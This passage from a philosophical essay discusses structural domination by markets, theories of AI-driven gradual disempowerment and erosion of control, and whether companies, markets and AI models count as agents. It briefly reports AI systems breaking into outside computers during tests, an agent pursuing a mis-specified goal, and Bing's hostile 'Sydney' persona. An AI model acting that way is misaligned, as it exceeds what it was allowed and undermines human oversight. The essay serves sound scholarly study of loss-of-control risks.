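Nobody has to direct norms of this kind. The Czech writer Václav Havel described a grocer under communism who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. He does it to protect himself, but he also helps extend the regime's power. Similarly, the owner in Marx's example copies the new method to save his business and so adds to the pressure on everyone else.

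However, the argument from standing gives limited support to the idea that markets rule everyone. Factory owners under pressure from competitors still have high standing, because the law protects their property and people listen to them. If domination is about unequal status, the market may well help to dominate workers, but it is hard to see how it could dominate their employers. Roberts needs a different argument to show that it does, and he offers one about choices.

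### Hoeksema on digital platforms

Hoeksema argues that understanding the power of digital platforms requires looking at structures as well as companies. He leaves open whether structures dominate people or only enable others to do so, because he thinks the practical conclusions are much the same either way.

Hoeksema argues that the companies' power comes from conditions that would outlast any one of them. These include business models that depend on personal data and on influencing behaviour, everyone's reliance on infrastructure that a few people own and outsiders can't inspect, and Silicon Valley's ideology about what the digital future will look like. Governments rely on this infrastructure too. Their Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, for example, ran on systems from Apple and Google's parent company. If one of these companies disappeared, its successor would face the same conditions and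 have the same reasons to exploit them. Hoeksema therefore thinks people should challenge the conditions, including the technical designs, and not just the present owners.

Hoeksema's opening example, though, is about an owner, Elon Musk, whom he compares to a king. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. By the end of the year, the company had fired about half its staff, restored previously banned accounts and briefly banned several journalists. In December, Musk asked users whether he should step down as head of the company, and 57.5% of more than 17 million votes said yes. He gave up the post of chief executive the following May but kept the company. The previous management had run the same platform differently, so it mattered a great deal who was in charge.

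Structures help to explain how one man could buy so much influence over public debate, so the example doesn't refute Hoeksema's argument. But they don't explain why he used that influence as he did. The structural account works better where different owners in the same position would act much the same way.

### Five firms and a system none of them wants

Suppose five parcel firms serve the same city. None wants software that sets every worker's pace minute by minute, because they all think it drives good people away. Then one firm runs short of money, adopts the software and cuts its prices. Within two years, the other four have done the same. As in Marx's example, each firm makes about as much money as before, but all the workers have to work faster.

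The facilitation view seems right that each worker has a master, the firm that employs her and imposes the pace, but it explains little about the firms' own position. A firm's rivals can together put it under pressure to adopt the software, but no single rival can force it to, and they have no common plan. Pettit and his co-author Christian List say that a mere collection of people doesn't dominate anyone. Otherwise every professor would be dominated by his students, who could drive him out of the lecture hall if they all decided to. So unless the market is itself an agent, the firms' owners have no master, and on Pettit's theory they are as free as they were before.

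The structural account explains why the workers would gain so little from a better master. If a kind woman bought one of the firms and switched the software off, her costs would rise, her customers would leave, and she would have to switch it on again or close. The account also explains why all five owners used the software even though they disliked it. It suggests that a law limiting the pace at all five firms would be a better remedy than an appeal to any one owner, which would probably fail. The law would give every owner what she originally wanted.

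But if a law could solve the problem, somebody could still control the system. A neorepublican might say that the firms dominate their workers because legislators allow it, and that voters can replace those legislators. This argument works as long as all the competitors are subject to the same legislature. If parcels could come from a neighbouring country with no such law, the city's legislators would be in the same position as a town that banned the ribbon loom. So whether anybody can control the market depends largely on whether competition extends further than any government's authority.

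It is less clear that the owners are *dominated*. They may be able to sell their firms and live on the money, which their workers can't do. And if pressure from other people's uncoordinated choices is enough for domination, a shopkeeper whose customers prefer the shop next door is dominated too, and the term becomes too broad.

### Whom to hold responsible

The biggest problem with the structural account is that it may leave nobody to hold responsible. Workers can strike against a firm or sue it, but they can't strike against competition or sue it. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he was less inclined than anyone to hold individuals responsible for social relations that had made them what they were. That is generous, but it also lets every employer excuse himself by saying that the market leaves him no choice, just as a delivery company can say that the algorithm cut a rider's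 pay.

This answer is often only partly true. The first parcel firm needed money, but no rival had forced it to adopt the software. The first owner in Marx's example was already making a shilling a day and changed his method to make three. Competition is a better excuse for the firms that followed than for the firm that began it. Even those followers may have to use the software, but they don't have to dismiss everyone who misses a target, or lobby against a law that would free them all from having to use it. Marx described factory owners who wrote their own rules and fines, and he claimed that some arranged them so that the owners earned more when workers broke the rules than when workers obeyed them.

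Marx himself mocked people who blamed the machine. He wrote a speech for Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, in which Sikes tells a jury that the knife is to blame for a cut throat and asks whether they want to abolish knives. An employer who blames the market has a better excuse than Sikes, since a knife puts no pressure on the man who holds it, but the employer is still partly responsible. Masin-Peters (2015), who compares Marx with the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, warns that thinkers who focus only on impersonal domination may overlook its personal forms. They can also miss the impersonal pressures on people if they look only at individuals.

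The political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis has a theory that allows for both. According to Hoeksema, he thinks domination involves a dominator, someone who is dominated, and a "regulator", either an agent or a norm, that governs the relation between them. Applied to the parcel firms, this would mean that each firm dominates its workers, while competition and the laws that permit it regulate how the firm does so. The workers could then hold their firm responsible for how it uses its power and the legislature responsible for the rules, though neither the firm nor the legislature could change the whole system alone. This seems better than either of the simpler accounts, although it doesn't show that the owners are dominated.

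It also matters whether the aim is to end domination or to regain control. Roberts tells Polychroniou that many socialists in the twentieth century objected to capitalism mainly because it was out of control. They came to care more about planning than about giving everyone equal power to resist others, and the resulting command economies were a catastrophe. An official who could set the pace of work at all five parcel firms would bring that market under human control, but he would be the workers' master if they couldn't contest his decisions.

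## The view that control is being lost by degrees

The factory owners in Marx's example had little choice about their machines, but they still needed people to run them and other people to buy the goods. Even an economy that nobody directed had to keep most people fed and able to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need for people has done much to make institutions serve them, and that AI could remove it. It argues that people could, over many years, give up control by letting AI take over one job after another, each time because it does the job better or more cheaply. The paper doesn't claim that humans have already lost control, and its argument doesn't depend on a machine seizing it.

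This view falls between the view that humans have already lost control and the view that losing control is a future event. It holds that loss of control is a gradual process that may have begun, and that people can still change its outcome.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on their work, taxes, consent and attention. A government may build schools because voters demand them, or because it needs clerks who can read and soldiers who can follow a map. The second reason applies even to a government that holds no elections. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed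 people.

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
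5. When one system stops serving people, it makes the others less likely to serve them.
6. If they all drift the same way, people could become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

None of these steps requires a machine that resists correction, as Bostrom's argument for a sudden takeover does. The process would continue even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. But step 3 requires AI to become a better substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work. If AI mainly makes human workers more productive, as most earlier machines did, institutions will still need people.

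### The economy

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own pay, and she can afford it because somebody pays her for her work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for over a century. So people both do most of the economy's work and decide much of what it produces.

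Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, think AI might compete for those jobs too. A company can copy software in minutes but needs years to train an expert. Employers also have to comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. The expectation of automation can also speed it up. If students think machines will do translators' work by the time they qualify, they won't train as translators, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to buy the machines.

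A gradual loss of control might look like prosperity, with people living well on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy goes to purposes they didn't choose, such as building ever more computing infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

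One objection is that people would still own the companies. In response, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is a good warning to anyone who hopes to keep their influence by owning a house and a pension. But it gives little reason to think that the owners of AI companies would lose control, since they are more like the factory owners who gained power than the landowners who lost it. Kulveit and colleagues' case that these owners would lose control relies on another claim, which extends Wiener's old worry to a whole economy: AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise it closely.

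### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread from person to person. Harmful ideas have often spread widely, but the damage was limited because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with people. If an idea could survive mainly among machines, it would no longer disappear when its human believers were ruined.

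Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the reports became part of the text on which companies trained later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm has been small. Sydney also relied on people more than the example suggests, because it spread when people found it fascinating and passed it on.

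Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their fear better when they compare human culture with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while losing most of its influence. This is the hardest part of the argument to test. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, so if people in 2040 prefer AI companions to human ones, it will be difficult to say whether they have lost influence over their culture or changed their minds.

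### The state

Governments need taxpayers, and they need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator has to avoid angering too many of them at once. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that rulers extended rights and services largely because they needed people in these ways. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education to build their economies, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

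Suppose a government collects 100 billion crowns a year in tax, 60% of it from wages and the rest from companies. Over ten years, AI takes over most work. The economy grows and tax revenue doubles, but only 10% of it now comes from wages.

| Billions of crowns a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 20 |
| Taxes on companies | 40 | 180 |
| Wage tax lost if a general strike halves the year's wages | 30 | 10 |
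| Company tax lost if firms that pay a tenth of it move abroad | 4 | 18 |
| Extra wage tax from a schools programme that raises wages by a tenth | 6 | 2 |

If the schools programme costs 5 billion a year, it used to bring in 1 billion more than it cost, and now it loses 3 billion. The government can afford the programme more easily than ever but no longer has a financial reason to fund it. Strikes have also become a weaker threat than companies leaving. A strike used to cost the treasury far more than the departure of a few companies, but now it costs less.

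Everyone would keep their vote under the changes in the table, and voters could insist on keeping the schools. But they would now have to rely on the vote alone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would be enough, partly because a government with automated police and surveillance might stop protests before they began. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant.

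The main evidence for this comes from *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states are less answerable to their people and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two countries better support Kulveit and colleagues' more careful claim, since their people are fairly comfortable but have little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their case doesn't show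 what happens when a state hardly needs its people at all.

### How each system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as well as protect people. The state could regulate an economy that stops serving people, and public opinion could correct the state if it fails. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence governments and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win laws that suit it, and spend the extra money it makes on more lobbying and advertising.

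Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but people would depend on a state that no longer needs them. The tax that *Position* recommends has the same problem, because it would increase the share of public revenue that comes from AI. Regulating what AI systems tell people would give the government more power over what its citizens hear. Giving citizens more direct votes would reduce that power but leave policy more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

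This shows that each remedy has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that none would work. Many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban advertisements for them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments had their own reasons for wanting healthy workers and taxpayers, and that AI would weaken those reasons. They accept that people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions or restricting what AI systems may own. But they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind its rivals.

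### The rising price of the off switch

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published two months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a similar process called "erosion of control". Hendrycks and colleagues list it as one of three ways to lose control of AI. The other two are someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system and automated AI research outrunning its safeguards. In their account, AI systems begin by writing emails, go on to run departments, and end up managing supply chains that no person could follow. By then, people have lost the skills to take back control. Armies couldn't give up AI either, because one that did would lose to one that hadn't.

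They compare the result to the electricity grid, which a country can't switch off without doing itself immense harm. The off switch for AI would still work, but using it would do more harm every year. Dependence could therefore make control "extremely costly" to regain, as in the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, even if no system resisted. The Report, however, sets such passive cases aside.

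People control the electricity grid without ever switching it off, because engineers repair and extend it while it is running and governments regulate its prices. The loss of skills is therefore more worrying than the disruption a shutdown would cause, since people who can't understand a system can't correct it while it runs. A gradual loss of control would also weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' own proposal that states deter reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. If a population's food and wages depended on the data centres, attacking them would be much harder to justify and much more likely to start a war.

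### Small harms and a final collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

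She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. The society collapses after a blackout that a healthier one might have survived.

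Kasirzadeh describes a process that builds up slowly and ends in an event everyone would notice. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is often grouped with Kasirzadeh's work, but it describes a process that may involve no such event, and public services such as trains might run better than ever. Anyone watching for signs of trouble could treat blackouts and market crashes as evidence of Kasirzadeh's process, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce lower crime and rising output.

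Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies both as "gradual loss of control" and offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. US share prices fell abruptly and rebounded within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost a trillion dollars, after one large sell order set off selling by automated traders. The crash took minutes, but it was possible only because firms had spent years handing trading over to algorithms. This fits Kasirzadeh's pattern better than Kulveit's. Prices recovered the same day, which is reassuring in one respect because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a society too weak to recover.

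### Whether the process has begun

Kulveit and colleagues say that the pressures already exist. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states compete to develop AI, and some people try to make relationships with chatbots more respectable. But people still make most economic choices, and only a small share has passed to algorithms, such as those that recommend products, trade shares or plan deliveries. Their evidence that people have already lost influence is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. If labour's share of US output has stayed near 60%, workers had not yet lost their place in the economy when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They call for measures of human influence, such as the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, which would help to settle the question.

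Kasirzadeh's evidence is mostly about harms that have already occurred, such as the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland. These cases show that democracies misuse surveillance, but not that the damage is accumulating faster than societies repair it. Her argument depends on the second claim, which only the thought experiment supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues write almost entirely about what may or will happen. They say that AI systems "initially" handle emails and administrative tasks, which companies use them for today, but they don't measure how far the process has gone since.

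None of them, then, shows that humans have lost a substantial amount of control to AI. The most they establish is that people already have reasons to hand it over. (*Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use chatbots, links the loss of control in individual conversations to Kulveit's process, but treats the latter as more permanent and structural.)

### Jedlička's objection

These accounts may underestimate how strongly people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts change. Jedlička thinks the missing feedback is mainly collective action, in which people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight. A society that gradually became powerless without a serious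 revolt would be unlike most societies in history.

English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and a few protesters have gone on hunger strike against its development. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it against such resistance.

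The fear of losing control could change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that AI will disempower everyone could instead prove false, because it frightens people into preventing that outcome. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that is caused by the expectation of a technological singularity and is powerful enough to redirect AI. The upheaval could happen before the technology arrives, or even if the technology never does.

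Defenders can say that Jedlička overstates what they leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative process zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, and she asks at what point negative feedback could no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and give reasons why each might stop working. Jedlička's historical examples also support the defenders. The machine-breakers lost, and the writers had bargaining power because the studios couldn't make films without them. People whose work nobody needs would have no such power if they went on strike.

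Resistance may also come too late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, workers would be most content while they still had the power to stop the process, and would have lost it by the time they were angriest. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that warnings might also go unheeded because governments rush to deal with visible crises, such as the failure of an industry, and neglect the slow decline in people's economic role. But this is a scenario set around 2049, which shows how people might fail to react but gives little evidence that they would.

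Jedlička's objection is stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so one region could keep control while another lost it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states compete, but they haven't shown that every careful country would fall so far behind that it had to give in. But resistance might not restore control. Jedlička accepts that governments might crush a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could go much as the gradual accounts predict for a long time before anyone rebelled. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but less to doubt that it could happen.

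### The year in which it becomes true

If humans lose control over machines gradually, it is hard to see how "we have lost control" could be false one year and true the next. It is similarly hard to see how a town that slowly came to depend on a single employer could have become dependent in a particular year.

One response is to measure human influence and choose a cut-off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. But if we say that control ends at 0.3, we have to explain why 0.31 is so much better than 0.29. A single number also doesn't show who has the influence, so a society could have the same score whether everyone had a modest say or a few people had a large one.

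Another response is to accept that there is no particular year in which control is lost, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not. There could be a period in which people clearly had control, a later one in which they clearly didn't, and a long stretch between them in which neither description fit. People will probably talk about losing control in this way, but that is little help to someone who wants to know how long there is left to act.

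In judging whether people have lost control, their ability to regain influence matters more than how much they have left. People under military occupation may have almost no say in how they are governed, then regain it five years later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and *reset* the goals that determine its future.

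Unlike influence, the ability to recover can disappear fairly suddenly during a steady decline. In the invented country, wage taxes fall from 60 billion crowns to 20 billion over ten years, or by 4 billion a year. Suppose that hospitals, police and pensions cost 50 billion, and that the AI companies would threaten to leave if the government tried to restrict them. After two years, wage taxes bring in 52 billion, so the government could let all the companies go and still pay for essentials. After three years, they bring in 48 billion, and it couldn't. The government loses the ability to overrule the companies during the third year, although wage taxes fall by the same amount as before and the companies may not have made their threat yet.

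A real government could borrow, cut spending or seize the data centres, so the date would be much less exact. The example also describes citizens losing control to other people, the owners of companies. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners could not correct their systems either. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh says where the point of no return would lie. Kulveit and colleagues list it among the questions for research, and Kasirzadeh leaves it for later work.

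A permanent loss of control would be hard to recognise at the time. Whether a loss is permanent depends partly on what people manage to do afterwards, so someone who announces in 2035 that humanity has lost control for good is making a prediction. It is easier to show that control remains. If a legislature passes a law that AI companies oppose, and the companies obey it, then the legislature could still correct them that year, at least on that subject. If no such law passes, the legislature may have lost the ability to correct them, or it may not have tried.

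## Whether a company, a platform or a market is an agent

Neorepublicans hold that only agents can dominate, so on their theory "the system rules us" is literally true only if the system is an agent. A rider who says this may mean a delivery company, a factory owner may mean the market, and a warehouse worker may mean an algorithm. Neorepublicans therefore need to ask whether each of these is an agent, while writers who accept structural domination don't.

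Whether something is an agent also affects how people can correct it. If a city bans one way of cutting labour costs, a company may look for another, lobby against the ban or move elsewhere. Floodwater may also get round a barrier, but it does so without searching for a weak point.

The tests for agency that philosophers and social scientists have proposed range from one that everything passes to one that excludes most animals.

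### Anything that makes a difference

The easiest test comes from actor-network theory, a method that the French philosopher Bruno Latour founded with Michel Callon and John Law. Simply Psychology's *Latour’s Actor Network Theory* defines an *actant* as anything that makes a difference in a situation, such as a person, machine, law or piece of software. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) calls this a "flat ontology", in which humans, objects, concepts and even fictional characters are all equally real, though some are stronger than others.

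A company, a delivery platform, a stock market and an AI system are all actants in Latour's sense. So is the drought that ruins a farmer, so neorepublicans must mean something else by an agent. Latour had a different aim. He opens *Reassembling the Social*, his introduction to actor-network theory, by objecting to social scientists who use "social" as if it named a kind of material, like "wooden". He wanted them to trace the connections between particular people and things instead of explaining events by "society" or "the economy". Someone who says that the market rules us therefore can't count on his support, because he would want to know which traders, contracts, screens and rules produced the effect.

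His method is useful in the warehouse. A supervisor might notice that Aleah was slow, but a scanner can record every pause. The scanner has no aims of its own, but it changes what Amazon can do to her. The philosopher of technology Brey (2014) has a good term for such things, "moral factors", which he prefers to "moral agents".

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a higher bar. They count something as an agent if it has three features:

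- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Such an agent needs no feelings, mental states or free will. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, since it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. But it does nothing until the temperature changes, and it never changes its own rule, so it fails the other two conditions.

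Whether something has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of details an observer chooses to consider. Suppose the warehouse software raises everyone's target after a fast week. A worker who sees only the number on her scanner will conclude that the rule has changed. An engineer who can read the code may see a fixed rule that takes last week's speeds as an input. The software is therefore adaptable at the worker's level but not at the engineer's.

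This makes the test awkward for deciding who dominates whom, because whether Aleah has a master shouldn't depend on whether she can read code. Figà-Talamanca raises another problem in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, where he notes that an octopus's tentacles also fit the three criteria. When a tentacle catches a crab, most people would say the octopus caught it, however cleverly the tentacle moved. A company's pricing software might similarly meet all three criteria and still be more like a tentacle than a whole animal.

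Floridi and Sanders can accept some of this, since they weren't trying to identify masters. They separate the ability to do good or evil from responsibility for it, and they allow animals and organisations to count as moral agents. Neorepublicans need a test for beliefs and goals.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we find out whether something is an agent by treating it as one. We assume that it has beliefs and goals, work out what it would do if it were rational, and see whether it does that. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) quotes his criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. A chess player can predict that a program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code, but attributing goals to a volcano does not help anyone predict its behaviour.

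Dennett's approach works well for companies. Anyone who knows that a delivery company wants to keep its labour costs down can predict that it will oppose a minimum wage for riders, even without knowing who works there.

But predictions can succeed for a long time even when they assume the wrong goal. Assuming that the AI agent that learned to collect a coin wanted the coin gave correct predictions until the researchers moved it. After that, assuming that the agent wanted to reach the coin's old location gave better ones. A claim about what a company or a program wants therefore needs evidence from unfamiliar situations.

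Markets are a harder case. Journalists write that the stock market "expects" lower interest rates or "fears" inflation. The first phrase is useful, because prices do summarise what traders expect. Markets even have a way of keeping their prices consistent, since if a share is cheaper in London than in New York, traders will buy it in one city and sell it in the other until the gap closes. But it is hard to say what the market wants. People who own shares want prices to rise, people who have bet on a fall want the opposite, and there is no price that the market as a whole is trying to reach. If anything in a market resembles a mind, it has beliefs but no desires. (The company that runs the stock exchange has goals, but it doesn't set the prices.)

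### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of group agents. List's definition of an intentional agent, which builds on their joint work, has three conditions:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs.

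List counts as an agent when he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Dennett thinks that being an agent just means being usefully interpretable as one. List treats this interpretability only as good evidence of agency, because he thinks an agent must really have beliefs and goals. A glove puppet is easy to interpret as an agent, but the beliefs and goals behind its movements are the puppeteer's.

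List thinks that companies, courts, universities and states can all be agents. He excludes the pedestrians in a street at a given moment, because ascribing a goal to all of them together explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because each person remains the agent even though they act together. A group agent's members may disagree bitterly about what it should do and struggle for power within it, but it is still an agent as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

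Some groups fall between these types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who walks into a posh restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners and waiters have never agreed to throw him out, but each of them can expect the others to help, so they are a latent team in Lovett's sense. Neorepublicans can therefore say that the restaurant's customers dominate the man, although they have no constitution or chairman. This argument doesn't extend to a stock market, because traders who sell in a panic aren't counting on one another's help, and each would prefer the others to wait until he has sold.

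### The discursive dilemma

A group's beliefs can't always be those of most of its members, as a puzzle known as the discursive dilemma shows. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, he does if there was a valid contract (P) and he did something the contract forbade (Q).

| | P: was there a valid contract? | Q: did he do what it forbade? | P and Q: does he owe damages? |
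|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The court has two obvious ways to avoid this. It can vote on P and Q and draw the conclusion that follows, but then the builder has to pay although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. Or it can vote only on whether he owes damages. He then pays nothing, but if the court has to explain why, it must deny either P or Q, each of which two of the three judges accept. A court that answers all three questions consistently will therefore disagree with most of its members about at least one of them.

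List and Pettit proved that other rules have the same problem as majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to a set of connected questions like these if it treats all members alike and settles each question in the same way, using only their opinions on that question. A group that wants to stay consistent has to let its answer to one question depend on what its members think about other questions.

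A group that votes on several questions separately can reach a conclusion that none of its members shares. For example, the three directors of a delivery company might agree to adopt new pricing software only if it is legal, saves money and doesn't drive too many riders away. One director doubts that it is legal, another that it will save money, and the third that the riders will stay. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company adopts software that all three directors think it should reject. This example makes Hillis's claim that organisations have goals different from their members' less mysterious, and it doesn't depend on a computer taking part in the decision.

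The dilemma shows that "the court found the builder liable" doesn't just mean that most of the judges did, but it doesn't prove that the court or the company is a separate agent. A spreadsheet could combine the votes in the same way and return the same verdict without being an agent. The case for agency is stronger when a group keeps its judgments and uses them later. If the court treats the contract as valid in its next case, or notices that two of its rulings conflict and corrects one, something besides the current votes is guiding its behaviour.

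The dilemma also doesn't show that members have lost control of the group. In the builder's case, the person who chooses the voting method decides who wins. The three directors could also propose a vote on the software as a whole, and they would reject it unanimously. They lose control of the company's view only if they can't change the procedure or don't notice its effect.

### Only a metaphor?

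People who object to talk of group agents often say that it is a figure of speech, and that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" means only that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to. List replies that social scientists can't make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as agents. He argues that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has the property, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists explain firms by assuming that they pursue profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit the economist's model of a selfish, rational agent better than any human being does.

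Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that humans find it hard to think clearly about large social systems, such as markets and states, so they imagine them as characters like Hercules or Peter Rabbit. If they are right, the usefulness of treating a company as an agent may reflect the limits of our own minds more than the nature of the company.

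Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They write that the older systems of modern life, by which they mean markets and bureaucracies, "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality". They also draw on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, to argue that a bureaucracy rarely has one coherent set of goals. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed, and it had no higher goal by which to decide. Officials at every level have to make such choices, and they adjust to one another as much as to orders from above.

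They seem right about markets. We can explain a rise in the price of wheat by the choices of farmers, millers and speculators, and it adds nothing to say that the wheat market wanted it. The claim is less convincing for bureaucracies. People also want incompatible things, and they are still agents. A bureaucracy can adopt a policy, find that it has failed and replace it, even after all the officials who wrote it have retired. Simon's point suggests instead that agency comes in degrees, and that an organisation is less of an agent the less it can settle its own conflicts.

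### Whether large AI models are agents

Farrell and colleagues apply the same argument mainly to AI. They think large models, such as those behind chatbots, are a new cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than intelligent agents or agents in the making. A market price summarises information about who can produce what and who wants it. A large model likewise summarises a vast body of text and pictures that people have made, and lets other people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

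According to Farrell and colleagues, real agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. Large models only generate text and images, and they make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. Farrell and colleagues don't think more data and computing power will change this, though they accept that some future artificial system could do what humans do.

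A model could be both a social technology and part of an agent. A company is a way of organising people, but on List's theory it can still have goals. The argument that Farrell and colleagues published in March 2025 also fits some AI systems better than others. They had in mind mainly models that answer when a user asks them something. By the summer of 2026, companies were using such models in systems that carried out long tasks, and some of these systems broke into outside computers during tests. A system that keeps track of what it has found, works towards an assigned result and tries another route when the first one fails seems to meet List's three conditions. A human chose its task, but List, unlike Farrell and colleagues, doesn't require an agent to invent its own goals, so part of the dispute is about what "agent" means.

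Their warning is still useful. When a chatbot writes "I want to be free", the sentence is poor evidence of a desire, because people have written similar sentences many times. A system's behavior in varied circumstances is better evidence, as it was with the coin.

### Counting the same act twice

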